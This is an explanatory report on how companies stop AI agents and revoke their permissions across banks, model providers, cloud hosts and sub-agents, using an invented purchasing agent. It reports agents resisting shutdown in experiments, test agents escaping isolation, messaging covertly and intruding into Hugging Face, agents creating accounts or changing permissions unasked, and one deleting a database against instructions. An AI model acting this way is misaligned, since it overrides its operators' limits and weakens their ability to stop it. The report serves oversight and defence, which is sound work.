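# Suspending AI agents and revoking their permissions across connected services

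## What has to stop when an AI agent works through other services

An AI agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it act through tools and services. It can read mail, pay bills, edit records and hand parts of a job to other agents, with occasional human supervision or none. An agent with access to a mail account can send a supplier an email that a chatbot would only draft for somebody to send. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies interrupt dangerous machinery, attributes this difference to direct access to file systems, browsers and outside services, which lets a system take actions that a chatbot would only describe.

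When an AI agent works through other services, much of what it does takes effect on computers that somebody else runs. A bank processes the payment, an AI company runs the model, and the agent's own software may sit on rented servers. Perez argues that no single "kill switch" can govern an agent, because many organizations share control over it and stopping it at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. Legislators and journalists often use the term for a single control that would stop an AI system completely and at once.

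The problem became pressing in 2026 partly because large companies were deploying agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,719 people conducted for the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. Among respondents at companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40 percent said their organization was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22 percent. These figures deserve some caution because they are self-reported and McKinsey advises companies on AI.

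Official surveys ask about AI of every kind, and their figures are lower. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) estimates from a Census Bureau survey that about 18 percent of American firms were using AI in April 2026, with sourcing among the business functions least likely to involve it. The ONS, the British statistics office, found that about 35 percent of businesses with ten or more employees were using AI in June, up from 12 percent in late 2023. Neither figure separates agents from chatbots, so the share of companies that let an agent spend money is unknown, though probably small.

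In July, OpenAI disclosed that a system under test had escaped its test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a machine-learning company. Two days later, two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. In roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 AI incidents Perez retained for analysis, nobody and nothing stopped the system. Where an agentic system could have been stopped but was not, the reason was mostly a lack of technical capacity. Two language models coded the incidents, which is a reason to treat the percentages as rough. Common practice is also unsettled. The American standards institute's cybersecurity centre is still taking comments, in NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence"), on how firms should identify agents and control what they may do.

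### The model emits a request and a program carries it out

A language model produces output, mostly text, and cannot open a mailbox or move money itself. To build an agent, a developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name and a form for its inputs, and writes a program that acts on the model's output. A tool call in that output is a structured request that gives the tool's name and the values to use. "The model never runs anything on its own", according to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers.

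The agent program, which engineers often call a harness, extracts the values from the tool call, runs the operation and sends the result back to the model. The model then responds with either another tool call, which repeats the loop, or a final answer. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same process in five steps, with the code running on the application's side.

A company can therefore stop the model without stopping the agent program, or the program without the model. If the agent program refuses to carry out payment requests, no money moves, even if the model keeps producing them. But if the program has already received a batch of requests, it may carry them out after the model has stopped. A dependable control has to sit outside the model, because instructing the model to make no more payments only changes what it is likely to output. A check in the agent program or at the bank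 can refuse a payment whatever the model outputs. Engineers call the location of such a check an enforcement point. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in guidance of August 2026, advised organizations not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model or an agent framework and, where possible, to separate the agent's execution from the service that runs the model.

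The one exception to this division of labour is a set of tools, including web search and code execution, that Anthropic runs on its own servers. A single request from a customer can set off several searches or code runs, up to a fixed limit, before any response comes back. The customer can leave such a tool switched off from the start, but the customer's program cannot approve or refuse each step.

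### A purchasing agent, with invented figures

This example and its figures are invented. A company uses an agent to handle purchasing. The agent reads a shared mailbox, checks the invoices that arrive there, submits payments to the company's bank and changes supplier records, such as addresses and bank-account numbers. It passes some documents to a sub-agent, run by another firm, for checking. The agent submits 36 payments an hour, averaging $2,500 each, and its tokens last 60 minutes.

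If the agent misbehaves, the harm comes to $100,000 an hour, with $90,000 from bad payments (36 × $2,500, or one every 100 seconds) and $10,000 from wrong changes to supplier records. To keep the arithmetic simple, the payment figure assumes the worst case, in which every payment is a loss. A real fault would probably spoil only some of them.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. In this scenario, an attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains the agent's privileges. The attacker can then alter contracts and approve payments without setting off alerts, and the logs look legitimate because every action runs under a trusted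 identity.

In the invented company, the agent program fetches an invoice for $2,500 from the mailbox and sends its text to the model. The model outputs a request to use the payment tool, with the supplier's name, account number and the amount filled in. So far, nothing has happened outside the two computers involved. The agent program then sends the bank an instruction with a token attached. The bank checks the token, accepts the instruction and puts it in a queue. Some time later, the bank moves the money to the supplier. Meanwhile, the agent program reports to the model that the bank accepted the payment, and the loop goes on to the next invoice.

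A permission is a right to perform a given kind of action on a given service, here submitting payments from one account. A credential is the key, password or token that proves to the service that the agent holds the permission. A token is a credential with a limited lifetime and purpose. The difference between permission and credential matters when stopping an agent, because a permission is an entry in somebody's records, while a credential is a piece of data that a thief can copy and often use just as the agent would. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers can steal keys and tokens when organizations leave them unchanged for long periods, share them among several agents or protect them poorly. They advise replacing long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete.

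A payment may no longer be proper even if the agent's token is still valid. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) lists what may have changed since the token was issued: another agent may have spent the whole amount allowed for the task, an earlier attempt at the same purchase may have gone through, or the company may have withdrawn its approval. The timing of the service's check also matters. The joint guidance describes systems that check an agent's rights only once, at start-up, and keep relying on that result. If the bank worked like that, the company could withdraw the agent's permission at noon and see payments continue because the bank was relying on a check made at nine.

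An agent may also delegate, passing some of its work or permissions to another agent, called a sub-agent. In the example, the purchasing agent may give the document checker a credential for reading part of the mailbox because the checker needs to see invoices. The sub-agent's operator may in turn use agents of its own. According to the joint guidance, agents can create sub-agents or follow long chains of delegation in ways that their operators do not always see, and a company cannot easily stop agents it does not know about.

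### Five meanings of "turning it off"

Suppose an employee notices payments to an unknown account and asks someone to turn the agent off. That could mean any of five things, and each leaves something different in place.

Stopping an agent could mean stopping new output from its model. If the model provider refuses the company's calls, or the company stops making them, the model produces no further payment requests. But this doesn't remove the requests that the agent program has already received or the instructions waiting at the bank.

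Suspending the agent goes further. The agent program halts temporarily and keeps a record of where it was so that it can resume. Suspension is attractive because it is easy to reverse if the alarm was false. However, the credentials remain valid. A stolen copy of the payment token would still work until the 60 minutes ran out, and the document checker at the other firm could continue any work it had already been given.

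Revoking a permission or credential makes services refuse later actions that depend on it, even if the agent program ignores an order to stop. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that revoking a credential does not cancel requests the agent has already submitted, and that preventing their effects requires coordination with the services executing them. For example, a bank that refuses the agent's next payment can still send one the agent requested earlier.

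Somebody also has to cancel the agent's unfinished work, which includes actions already queued, scheduled or sent when the order to stop came. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) treats this as a separate problem from revoking a token. MCP and A2A, two protocols that connect agents to tools and to one another, let a task be cancelled, but only if the other side cooperates, and neither guarantees that remote work already under way will be rolled back. The company may also lack the information it needs to cancel. An opinion piece in Gulf News describes a business that has to find out whether a payment its agent has already sent is pending, complete or still possible to stop. A wrong guess either way is costly. For example, if the agent lost contact with the bank just after sending the instruction, the payment may have gone through, and a second attempt would then pay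 the supplier twice.

People who ask for an off switch tend to assume they are getting the fifth meaning, undoing completed work, but none of the other four does this. To reverse a payment, the company may have to ask the recipient to return the money. It also has to restore each altered supplier record from an earlier copy. Until it does, an employee who pays a supplier by hand may send the money to the wrong account, even days after the agent was turned off. Some effects cannot be undone. If the agent emailed a confidential price list to a competitor, the company can apologise or sue, but the competitor will still know the prices.

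### Who holds which switch

The example involves five organizations. The deployer is the company that put the agent to work, and the provider supplies the model.

| Organization | Its part in the example | What it can switch off |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Runs the model | The company's access to the model, and any tools on the provider's own servers |
| Deployer | Runs the agent program; controls the mailbox and the supplier records | The agent program, and the agent's access to the mailbox and the records |
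| Cloud operator | Rents out the servers that the agent program runs on | Those servers and their network connections |
| Bank | Receives payment instructions and moves the money | The agent's access to payments, and payments that are not yet final |
| Sub-agent's operator | Runs the document checker | The document checker and its unfinished jobs |

The deployer has the widest reach, since it controls the agent program and can ask the others to act, but it cannot withdraw a payment from the bank's queue by itself. The cloud operator can halt the agent program by cutting off the servers, but this also halts anything else the company runs on them, possibly including the logs it needs to work out what went wrong. The bank can block every payment but knows nothing about the supplier records.

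The provider has less control than talk of kill switches implies. It can withhold the model from one customer or all of them, but Gulf News notes that controlling its own service does not automatically give it control over copies that others run independently. If the company had downloaded a model and run it on rented servers, the first row of the table would be empty, and stopping new output would be up to the company and its cloud operator.

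## Where a connected agent can be stopped, and what keeps running

Someone could stop the purchasing agent at any of the six places Perez identifies: the model's output, the interfaces to tools and services, the server running the agent program, the servers running the model, the processors inside those servers, and the power supply. Perez doesn't claim the list is complete, and its order is not a shutdown sequence.

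The company needs to know how much of the agent's activity each halt would stop. When an employee raises the alarm, the model may be about to produce more payment requests, and the agent program may be holding requests it has not yet carried out. The bank has payments in its queue, and the document checker at the other firm is partway through a batch of invoices.

### Six places to halt an agent

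The model provider controls the model's output and can refuse calls made with the company's key without affecting other customers. The agent program keeps running, and it still has the requests it already holds. Developers often configure a second provider as a fallback for outages, and an agent program with that setting would continue with a different model.

The interfaces connect the agent program to the mailbox, the bank and the supplier records, and the deployer usually controls them. Cutting a connection makes every request for that service useless, including those the agent program already holds. On the illustrative figures, cutting the payment connection alone would prevent $90,000 of the $100,000 hourly harm, while wrong changes to supplier records would still cost $10,000 an hour. Perez warns that a program cut off from one tool may retry, use another tool or take another route.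 For example, if the purchasing agent can send mail, it could ask a clerk in accounts to pay the invoice, and the clerk might well do so because requests from purchasing are routine.

Shutting down the server that runs the agent program has a wider effect, because the agent loses all its tools at once. Either the deployer or the cloud operator can do this. However, the program can start again on another machine, because cloud services commonly restart stopped software automatically, since most stoppages are crashes. If an employee shuts down the server but forgets to turn off automatic restarts, the purchasing agent may be running again a minute later.

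The servers that run the model usually belong to a different firm, the provider. Turning them off stops the model's output more thoroughly than refusing one customer's key, but it also cuts off the many other customers who use the same servers. A hospital that drafts letters with the model would lose it because an unrelated company's agent was paying the wrong people. Anthropic faced a similar problem in June 2026, when a government order required it to sort its users by nationality. It could not do so, and it withdrew two models from everyone. Turning off the model's servers also would not stop the agent program, which runs on its own server, or recall the tool calls it had already issued.

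Frontier models run on specialized processors, and Perez names chip makers and regulators as the parties who typically control this site. For now they mostly control who may buy the chips, since export controls govern acquisition and not operation. Perez cites a 2024 proposal by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers to go further, with a security module that would tie a chip's functioning to a licence key that would need periodic renewal. That might be useful against a model that nobody should be running. It would be too blunt for a faulty purchasing agent, because disabling one chip could cut off many customers, and the agent program can run without such chips.

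A utility or data centre can cut the power to a building, which stops whatever runs there. But the model and the agent program are often in different buildings, so one cut may stop only one of them. A sudden cut may also corrupt the logs investigators need to find out what the agent did. It doesn't affect payments the bank has already accepted, because those are on the bank's computers, which have their own power.

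The table applies each halt to the purchasing agent, assuming that whoever controls the site halts all of it.

| Site of the halt | New requests from the model | Requests held by the agent program | Payments queued at the bank | Document checker's jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output | Stop | Continue | Continue | Continue |
| Interfaces to tools and services | Continue, without effect | Stop | Continue | Continue |
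| Agent program's server | Stop | Stop, unless the program restarts | Continue | Continue |
| Model's servers | Stop, for every customer | Continue | Continue | Continue, unless the checker uses the same model |
| Processors under the model | Stop, for every customer | Continue | Continue | Continue, unless the checker uses the same model |
| Power supply | Depends on the building | Depends on the building | Continue | Continue |

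Shutting down the agent program's server and also cutting the interfaces works better than doing either alone, because if the program restarts elsewhere, its connections will be closed. The bank's queue and the document checker's jobs will keep running, so the company has to call the bank and the firm that runs the checker to stop them.

### The channel missing from the list

The six sites suit a single agent with its own connections. The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 involved many agents and exposed a site missing from the list. OpenAI first described one system straying from its task, but later reports by OpenAI and the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research replaced that account. Perez, drawing on those reports, writes that OpenAI had intended to keep some 1,200 agents isolated from one another during a test, but the agents found a way to communicate. They exchanged more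 than 70,000 messages on their own board, and about 700 joined the attack.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from. According to Perez, OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. When Hugging Face stopped the intrusion, it could therefore act only on its own systems, and OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were the source. If the same agents had been active in other companies' systems, each of those companies would have needed to notice and respond separately.

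The missing site was the channel the agents used to communicate, a shared store of software components that OpenAI had meant them to read but not modify. Closing such a channel could make it much harder for a group of agents to act together. This option is easy to overlook, perhaps because it doesn't turn off any agent, model or server.

In the purchasing example, the purchasing agent and the document checker both read a shared mailbox. Suppose the purchasing agent leaves a message there asking for a supplier's details to be checked again, and an employee then shuts the agent down. The document checker may still find the message hours later and start work on it. Shared folders, calendars and databases can have the same effect, although the people who set them up seldom think of them as connections between agents.

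Suppose the bank immediately blocks the purchasing agent's bad payments, but the company takes four days to work out which of its programs is responsible. The agent would keep making wrong changes to supplier records for those 96 hours. At the illustrative rate of $10,000 an hour, that comes to $960,000.

### Drawing the map beforehand

A company can shorten that search by recording, before it deploys an agent, everything the agent can reach and who can cut each connection. The record starts with an inventory of agents, including those that employees have installed without telling anyone. Security companies sell software that does part of this work. In September, CrowdStrike (2026) announced Falcon Guardian, which searches Windows and macOS computers for running and dormant agents and lists who deployed each one. Such software can search only machines where the company has installed it, so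 it would miss the document checker, which runs at another firm, and any other agents that firm uses. The company has to ask the firm about those, and ideally put the answer in the contract.

Each agent also needs its own identity, an account that no person or other program uses. If three programs share one password to the supplier records, all three appear under the same name in the access log, and nobody can revoke a faulty program's access without cutting off the other two. An employee who knows this may hesitate to act, with $10,000 an hour at stake. Separate identities can also limit what agents do together. A CrowdStrike representative told SiliconANGLE that giving each agent in a swarm like the one at Hugging Face a unique identifier would keep the agents from jointly using systems they had no right to enter. This is a vendor's claim about its own product. The reasoning is sound, but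 identifiers don't stop agents from working together through a shared channel they are all allowed to use.

Once the company has listed its agents, it can check which service each credential gives access to and who could cut off that access. For the purchasing agent, the result might look like this (the roles and the company are invented).

| Connection | What the agent uses to get in | Who can cut it | Also worth recording |
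|---|---|---|---|
| Agent program to model | Key from the provider | Administrator of the company's account with the provider | Any fallback provider |
| Agent program to mailbox | Mail token | Mail administrator | Other agents that read the mailbox |
| Agent program to bank | Payment token | Finance manager, or the bank | The bank's out-of-hours number |
| Agent program to supplier records | Database token | Database administrator | Where the earlier copies are |
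| Document checker to mailbox | Credential passed on by the purchasing agent | Mail administrator | How to reach the checker's operator |
| Agent program to its server | Cloud account | Cloud administrator | Automatic restart settings |

The column of people is probably the most likely to be wrong. An administrator may have left, or the finance manager may have permission to approve payments but not to block them. Each person listed needs a deputy, and both should have logged in to the relevant controls at least once. According to DIGIT, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends that organizations with higher-risk uses make named individuals or groups responsible for an agent's activity and monitor it in real time.

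Some connections are hard to see because they run through another service. Many online services send password-reset links by email, so an agent that reads a mailbox may be able to get back into an account whose password the company has just changed. The map therefore has to show which accounts use the shared mailbox for recovery. The simplest remedy is to switch those accounts to a recovery address whose mailbox no agent can read.

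An agent can also add connections after the company has mapped its existing ones. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them*, written for chartered accountants, describes tests by AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute. The agents considered creating new accounts to continue their work, and they shared accounts with other agents pursuing the same goal. AISI cautioned that everyday users should not expect the same results. It had disabled safeguards against misuse and given the agents unrestricted access to the internet. A company can and should restrict that access.

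### Restricting the network in advance

The National Cyber Security Centre published its interim advice in a blog post on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had authorized. Infosecurity Magazine reports that formal guidance will eventually replace it. The centre recommends blocking an agent's network connections by default and permitting only those to destinations on an allowlist, according to SC Magazine UK. It also wants organizations to be able to halt an agent immediately.

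For the purchasing company, the allowlist would contain the model provider, the mail service, the bank, the supplier records and the document checker. It would also serve as a record of the agent's network connections, and would be hard to let go out of date because a connection missing from the list doesn't work. An administrator could also use the list to cut a connection quickly. Deleting the bank's address, for example, would stop new payment instructions from that agent while the rest of its work continued.

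The same method works on the link between an agent and its model. The centre advises separating the agent's execution from the service that runs the model where possible, which makes that link easier to isolate. If the two are separate systems with only one permitted connection, the company can cut it without the provider's help and without other customers losing the model. The agent program would still have the requests it had already received, so the administrator would also have to cut the links to the bank and the records.

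According to DIGIT, the centre says agents should always run in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits which files and network resources they can use. For particularly high-risk activities, it considers an isolated, disconnected environment the most robust choice, with the necessary tools and information downloaded beforehand. A purchasing agent can't work entirely this way because it needs a connection to make payments. But the company could have an agent check invoices in a disconnected environment and list proposed payments, then use a small conventional program to submit the ones an employee approves. This arrangement is slower and gives up some of what the company wanted from an agent.

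The joint guidance from Australia and its partners is stricter. The Australian Cyber Security Centre page that presents it advises organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which seems to rule out paying invoices. A company that still uses an agent to pay invoices has even more reason to refuse any connection if the map shows nobody who can cut it.

### Keeping the controls out of the agent's reach

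A map of this kind is useful only if the agent cannot change what the map describes. In controlled experiments, some models have sabotaged the mechanism meant to shut them down, even when explicitly instructed to allow shutdown. Perez notes that the scenarios were stylized and do not show how common such behaviour is. Perez also describes the opposite failure, in which a stranger adopted the display name of an agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. The agent complied without checking who he was, erasing its files and handing him its administrator rights.

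Both failures come from relying on a model to respond correctly to a message. A stop order should therefore go to an enforcement point that the agent cannot alter, and the person giving the order should have to prove their identity there.

For the purchasing agent, this means withholding some permissions that might look harmless. The agent should not be able to edit its own allowlist, issue itself new credentials, start servers, change the restart settings or alter its logs. A company might grant these permissions because an agent that can fix its own access problems generates fewer calls to the help desk, but doing so effectively lets the agent control whether it can be stopped.

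The stop order should not pass through the agent. If the agreed procedure is to email "stop" to the shared mailbox, stopping the agent depends on the agent program fetching the message and the model responding as intended. An employee who signs in to the cloud account can shut down the server without relying on either step.

### What one commercial kill switch reaches

CrowdStrike announced AI Kill Switch, an addition to Falcon Guardian, on 3 November 2026. Chief executive George Kurtz said companies building agents "never had the off button, and now they do", according to The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents*. In September, a company representative had told SiliconANGLE that CrowdStrike did not have a kill switch, at least not in the form customers might expect.

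CrowdStrike says a security team can terminate an agent "where it runs", block it from launching again and cut off its access to the company's network. An authorized administrator has to trigger the action, and the software records it. But CrowdStrike also says the software stops the agent "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint". The gateway is a central point through which a company routes the traffic between its agents and AI models. An endpoint is a computer that runs the agent program, such as an employee's laptop. So as of the announcement, CrowdStrike could stop an agent's traffic at the gateway but had not yet released the part that ends the program on the machine itself.

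In a companion release, CrowdStrike (2026) argues that rival tools that only monitor the network can't stop an agent's actions, because the agent executes on the endpoint. It also says these tools detect nothing when an agent uses a model stored on the same machine. A stop at the gateway appears to have the same weaknesses until the endpoint version arrives. Cutting network access partly compensates, since a program that can't reach the bank can't submit a payment, but the program could still change files on its own computer.

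Two other features may matter to the purchasing company. One extends Falcon Guardian to agents that run on cloud servers, and the other controls what each agent's identity may access. The companion release lists both separately from the features it marks as available today, and describes the identity controls in the future tense. CrowdStrike advises customers to base their purchases on features that are currently available. Since the purchasing agent runs on a rented server, a buyer would need to ask whether the product covers it yet. The two releases also differ on the scope of the block on relaunching. One limits it to a chosen computer or group of computers, while the other describes it as organization-wide.

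Other vendors sell similar controls. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* mentions one from Straiker that can suspend a single agent or revoke its access to particular tools, and one from Trust3 AI that can act automatically when an agent's security score falls below a set level. The article reports no tests of how well any of them work. CrowdStrike does not claim in its releases that it can cancel work at another organization, such as the payments in the bank's queue.

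## Choosing between restricting, suspending and shutting down

The company usually has to respond to a problem with the purchasing agent before it knows the cause. If the agent has misread one supplier's invoices, shutting it down also delays payments to every other supplier, but if a thief is using its credentials, pausing work on that one supplier does almost nothing to stop the thief.

Graded interventions range from closer monitoring to full shutdown. NHI Mgmt Group, which runs courses on the security of software accounts, argues that an abrupt stop can cause a second incident when a bank or hospital depends on the agent's work. Its analysis draws on a blog post by Cerbos, which sells software for controlling permissions and so has an interest in the argument.

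### Nine interventions, in order

The table applies nine interventions to the purchasing agent, roughly in order of how much work they stop.

| Intervention | What it blocks | What keeps running | When it is too weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer logging | Nothing | Everything | Harm is already under way |
| Rate limits | Actions above a set number or value per hour | Everything below the limit | One action can do serious damage |
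| Human approval for consequential actions | Payments and record changes that nobody has approved | Reading, drafting and routine actions | Reviewers can't keep up, or harm comes from an action nobody thought consequential |
| Read-only access | Payments, record changes and outgoing mail | Reading and analysis | The agent is passing on what it reads |
| Removal of one tool | Whatever the agent does through that tool | All its other tools | The agent can get the same result another way |
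| Suspension of one task or customer | Work on, say, one supplier's invoices | Work for all other suppliers | The fault lies in the agent, not the task |
| Suspension of one agent | That agent's new actions | Other agents, including its copies | The copies share the fault, or a thief holds the credentials |
| Suspension of all copies | New actions by every copy | Other kinds of agent | Other agents use the same faulty tool or model |
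| Full shutdown | The agent programs, their connections and their credentials | Payments queued at the bank and jobs at other firms | The harmful instructions have already gone out |

How restrictions rank by strictness depends on the agent. For an agent that can make payments and edit supplier records, read-only access is stricter than removing the payment tool because it also prevents changes to those records.

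Closer logging only provides information. At the illustrative rate, a real fault costs $100,000 for every hour the company spends watching, so logging suits weak suspicions. A rate limit of six payments an hour instead of 36 reduces the worst-case harm from payments from $90,000 an hour to $15,000. But the agent could still pay a single false invoice for $200,000, so the company should also limit the total value of payments.

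Human approval works only if it comes before the action. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* criticizes guidance from the University of California, Berkeley, for relying on checkpoints that start a review after, for example, a certain number of calls to other services. By then the agent may have already made the important decisions. The article prefers a gate, which requires a person to authorize each sensitive action before the agent can carry it out. Although the article promotes a rival set of controls, the distinction holds for payments, because they are much easier to refuse than to recover.

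The approval must also come from a person. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* notes that a confirmation is meaningless if the agent can click the approve button itself. For riskier requests, it recommends requiring something the agent cannot produce, such as a fingerprint check or a tap on a security device.

Approval is slow, however. If checking an invoice takes five minutes, one clerk gets through 12 an hour, and the company needs three clerks to keep up with the agent. ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation* cites a survey of 800 IT leaders in Britain and the United States by the author's own company. A quarter of organizations required human review before high-risk AI actions, down from 40 percent six months earlier. The time that review takes may help explain the drop.

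Restricting agents to read-only access doesn't require clerks. Snowflake, which runs databases for other companies, lets an administrator limit what agents may do across a whole account or for one user. Users can also set a limit for a single session. Snowflake's *Secure AI Agents* gives an example in which agents can read data throughout the account but write only to a practice database. The limit applies to sessions that Snowflake recognizes as an agent's. Outside agents have to identify themselves, so one that logs in as an ordinary employee would presumably escape the limit. The limit also doesn't apply at the bank, where the company would have to arrange a separate restriction.

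Suspending one task is useful when the problem is confined to that task. TechTarget describes a "session quarantine", which pauses a problematic thread or queue of transactions without crashing the agent. A company could use it to hold all invoices from one supplier whose bank details had just changed. But if the agent's instructions are at fault, it will mishandle other suppliers' invoices too.

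A company may run dozens of copies of an agent, and finding them one at a time takes too long. Microsoft's identity system, Entra, can base each agent's identity on a blueprint, a template whose permissions every agent of that type inherits. An administrator can disable all the agents that share a blueprint at once, according to Virtualization Review's *AI Agents Taking Over the World* (2026). Agents built with Microsoft's own tools get such an identity automatically, while those from other suppliers need extra work to get one.

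### Stopping safely in factories and chemical plants

Advocates of an AI kill switch often compare it to the red button beside a factory machine. That button does not always cut the power at once. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop:

- In a category 0 stop, the motors lose power immediately and the moving parts coast to rest.
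- In a category 1 stop, the controls use power to bring the machine to rest and then cut it.
- In a category 2 stop, the controls bring the machine to rest and leave the power on.

An emergency stop must be either category 0, which cuts the power immediately, or category 1, which uses power to stop the machine and then cuts it. The choice depends on the machine's risks. Cutting the power immediately can make the machine take longer to stop. A heavy saw blade may spin for minutes after the motor loses power, while a powered brake could stop it in seconds.

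A category 0 stop would end the purchasing agent's program and cut its connections in the middle of whatever it was doing. In a category 1 stop, the program would take no new invoices, record the results of payments it had already sent, and then lose its credentials. An ordinary suspension resembles category 2, because the agent stops acting but its credentials remain valid. By analogy with the standard, suspension alone shouldn't count as an emergency stop.

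Process plants, such as refineries and chemical works, are harder to shut down safely because their contents can go on reacting after the operators have switched everything off. At a chemical works near Seveso in Italy in July 1976, workers stopped an unfinished batch before the weekend and turned off the stirrer. The mixture continued to heat up, and hours later the reactor released a cloud containing dioxin over the surrounding towns. Perez classes the process plant as a case of sequenced shutdown, in which the order of the steps matters. Operators may have to stop the feed but keep the cooling and stirring on until the plant reaches a safe state, in which the stopped system and whatever depends on it do no further harm.

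An agent's work can be unsafe to interrupt for a similar reason. Suppose the agent has paid an invoice but not yet marked it as paid when the company cuts every connection. A clerk who takes over the next morning sees an unpaid invoice and pays it again. The company could avoid this by closing the payment connection first and the connection to the records a minute later. Conventional software should record the payment, since the company is stopping the agent because nobody trusts it. If an attacker has taken control of the agent, even a minute's delay may do more harm than a double payment.

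NHI Mgmt Group advises companies to decide in advance which workflows they can shut down completely and which they need to scale back gradually. A company can probably shut down its purchasing workflow completely, since most suppliers will wait a few hours for payment. An agent that allocates hospital beds would need a fallback service before anyone could switch it off safely.

### A rule for choosing

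Suppose an employee reports a strange payment, and finding the cause will take T hours. Each intervention has an expected loss for that period:

Expected loss = p × h × (1 − c) × T + k × T

Here p is the probability that the agent is misbehaving, h is the harm per hour if it is, c is the share of that harm the intervention blocks, and k is the hourly loss from work the intervention stops or delays. The first part of the formula is the harm the intervention does not block, and the second is the loss from the intervention itself, which the company bears even if the alarm was false. The formula assumes that the intervention takes effect at once, but revoking a permission across every service may take time.

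For the purchasing agent, the illustrative harm is $100,000 an hour, and the investigation takes four hours. Removing payment permission has c = 0.9, since payments account for $90,000 of the $100,000, and costs $800 an hour because clerks have to make payments by hand. Full suspension has c = 1 and costs $3,000 an hour. Doing nothing has c = 0 and no hourly cost.

| Probability of misbehaviour | Do nothing | Remove payment permission | Suspend the agent |
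|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | $2,000 | $3,400 | $12,000 |
| 0.06 | $24,000 | $5,600 | $12,000 |
| 0.22 | $88,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| 1 | $400,000 | $43,200 | $12,000 |

At a probability of 6 percent, removing payment permission costs less than half as much as suspension. Suspension becomes the better choice above 22 percent, which is its extra hourly cost ($2,200) divided by the extra hourly harm it blocks ($10,000). Doing nothing is cheapest only below about 0.9 percent, so almost any serious suspicion justifies removing the agent's payment permission.

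The length of the investigation, T, doesn't affect which intervention is cheapest, because both parts of the formula grow in proportion to it. An employee can therefore choose without knowing whether the investigation will take one hour or ten. The length would matter if the hourly cost rose over time, for example because suppliers began charging late fees on the second day.

Companies should also apply the formula to their other options. Read-only access blocks payments and record changes, which cause all the harm in the example. If read-only access cost $2,000 an hour, the loss over four hours would be $8,000 whatever the probability, $4,000 less than with suspension.

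### What the rule leaves out

The formula treats harm as a steady financial loss, but some harm happens all at once. In April, an agent deleted a production database and its backups in nine seconds, according to ITWeb's *Every agent is a database user*. The agent had been instructed not to do this, but its token gave it the permissions to do so. Responding to an alert would not have helped, because the deletion was finished before anyone could have read one. The company needs to restrict actions like this from the start.

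The risk of a large one-off loss also affects the choice between interventions. Suppose a misbehaving agent has a 2 percent chance of emailing out a confidential contract during the four hours, and the leak would cost $1 million. Suspension removes that risk but revoking payment permission does not, so the probability at which suspension becomes the better choice falls from 22 percent to about 15 percent.

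Estimates of p are likely to be poor. Few employees could say whether a strange payment means a 10 percent or a 30 percent chance that something is wrong, and the two estimates lead to different decisions. However, suspending the agent when the true probability is 6 percent wastes only $6,400, while merely removing payment permission from an agent that is certainly misbehaving wastes $31,200. An employee who thinks the probability could be either 5 percent or 50 percent, with no reason to prefer either, should use the average, 27.5 percent, and suspend the agent.

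The agent may also find a way around the restriction, in which case c is lower than the company thinks. Biometric Update describes an assistant that was meant to file requests for access to documents and dashboards. When a tester mentioned during development that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permission directly, although nobody had told it to. If the purchasing agent fell back on emailing clerks, removing its payment permission might block only 60 percent of the harm. At a probability of 6 percent, removing the permission would then cost $12,800, slightly more than suspension.

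### Triggers and false alarms

Many companies want software to detect trouble and respond by itself, because they can't rely on an employee noticing an odd payment. The simplest version, which TechTarget calls a circuit breaker, halts part of an agent's activity when a measurement such as spending passes a limit.

Limits on individual actions can miss a harmful sequence. An agent may read a confidential file, write a summary and email it to an outsider, and each step may look acceptable alone. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, built a monitor that tries to predict such violations. After every step it records three things about the agent's work so far:

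- the most sensitive data the agent has seen, on a five-level scale from none to credentials
- the most powerful kind of tool it has used, from reading files to connecting to a network
- whether its actions can be undone

Twelve fixed rules use these to assign one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. The "violated" level is permanent because actions such as sending an email can't be undone.

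The monitor then treats the agent's progress as a Markov chain, a model in which the chances of the next state depend only on the present one. Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated these chances from records of earlier runs. At the mild level, for example, an agent had a 74 percent chance of staying there at the next step, a 13 percent chance of rising to elevated and a 13 percent chance of going straight to a violation. Raising the matrix of these chances to the fifth power gives the probability of a violation within five steps, which is 46 percent from the mild level. This probability was 85 percent for research and communication tasks but below 5 percent for system administration and debugging, so the monitor keeps a separate matrix for each type of task. When the probability passes a threshold, the monitor blocks the action, warns the agent, pauses for a person's approval or suggests something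 safer.

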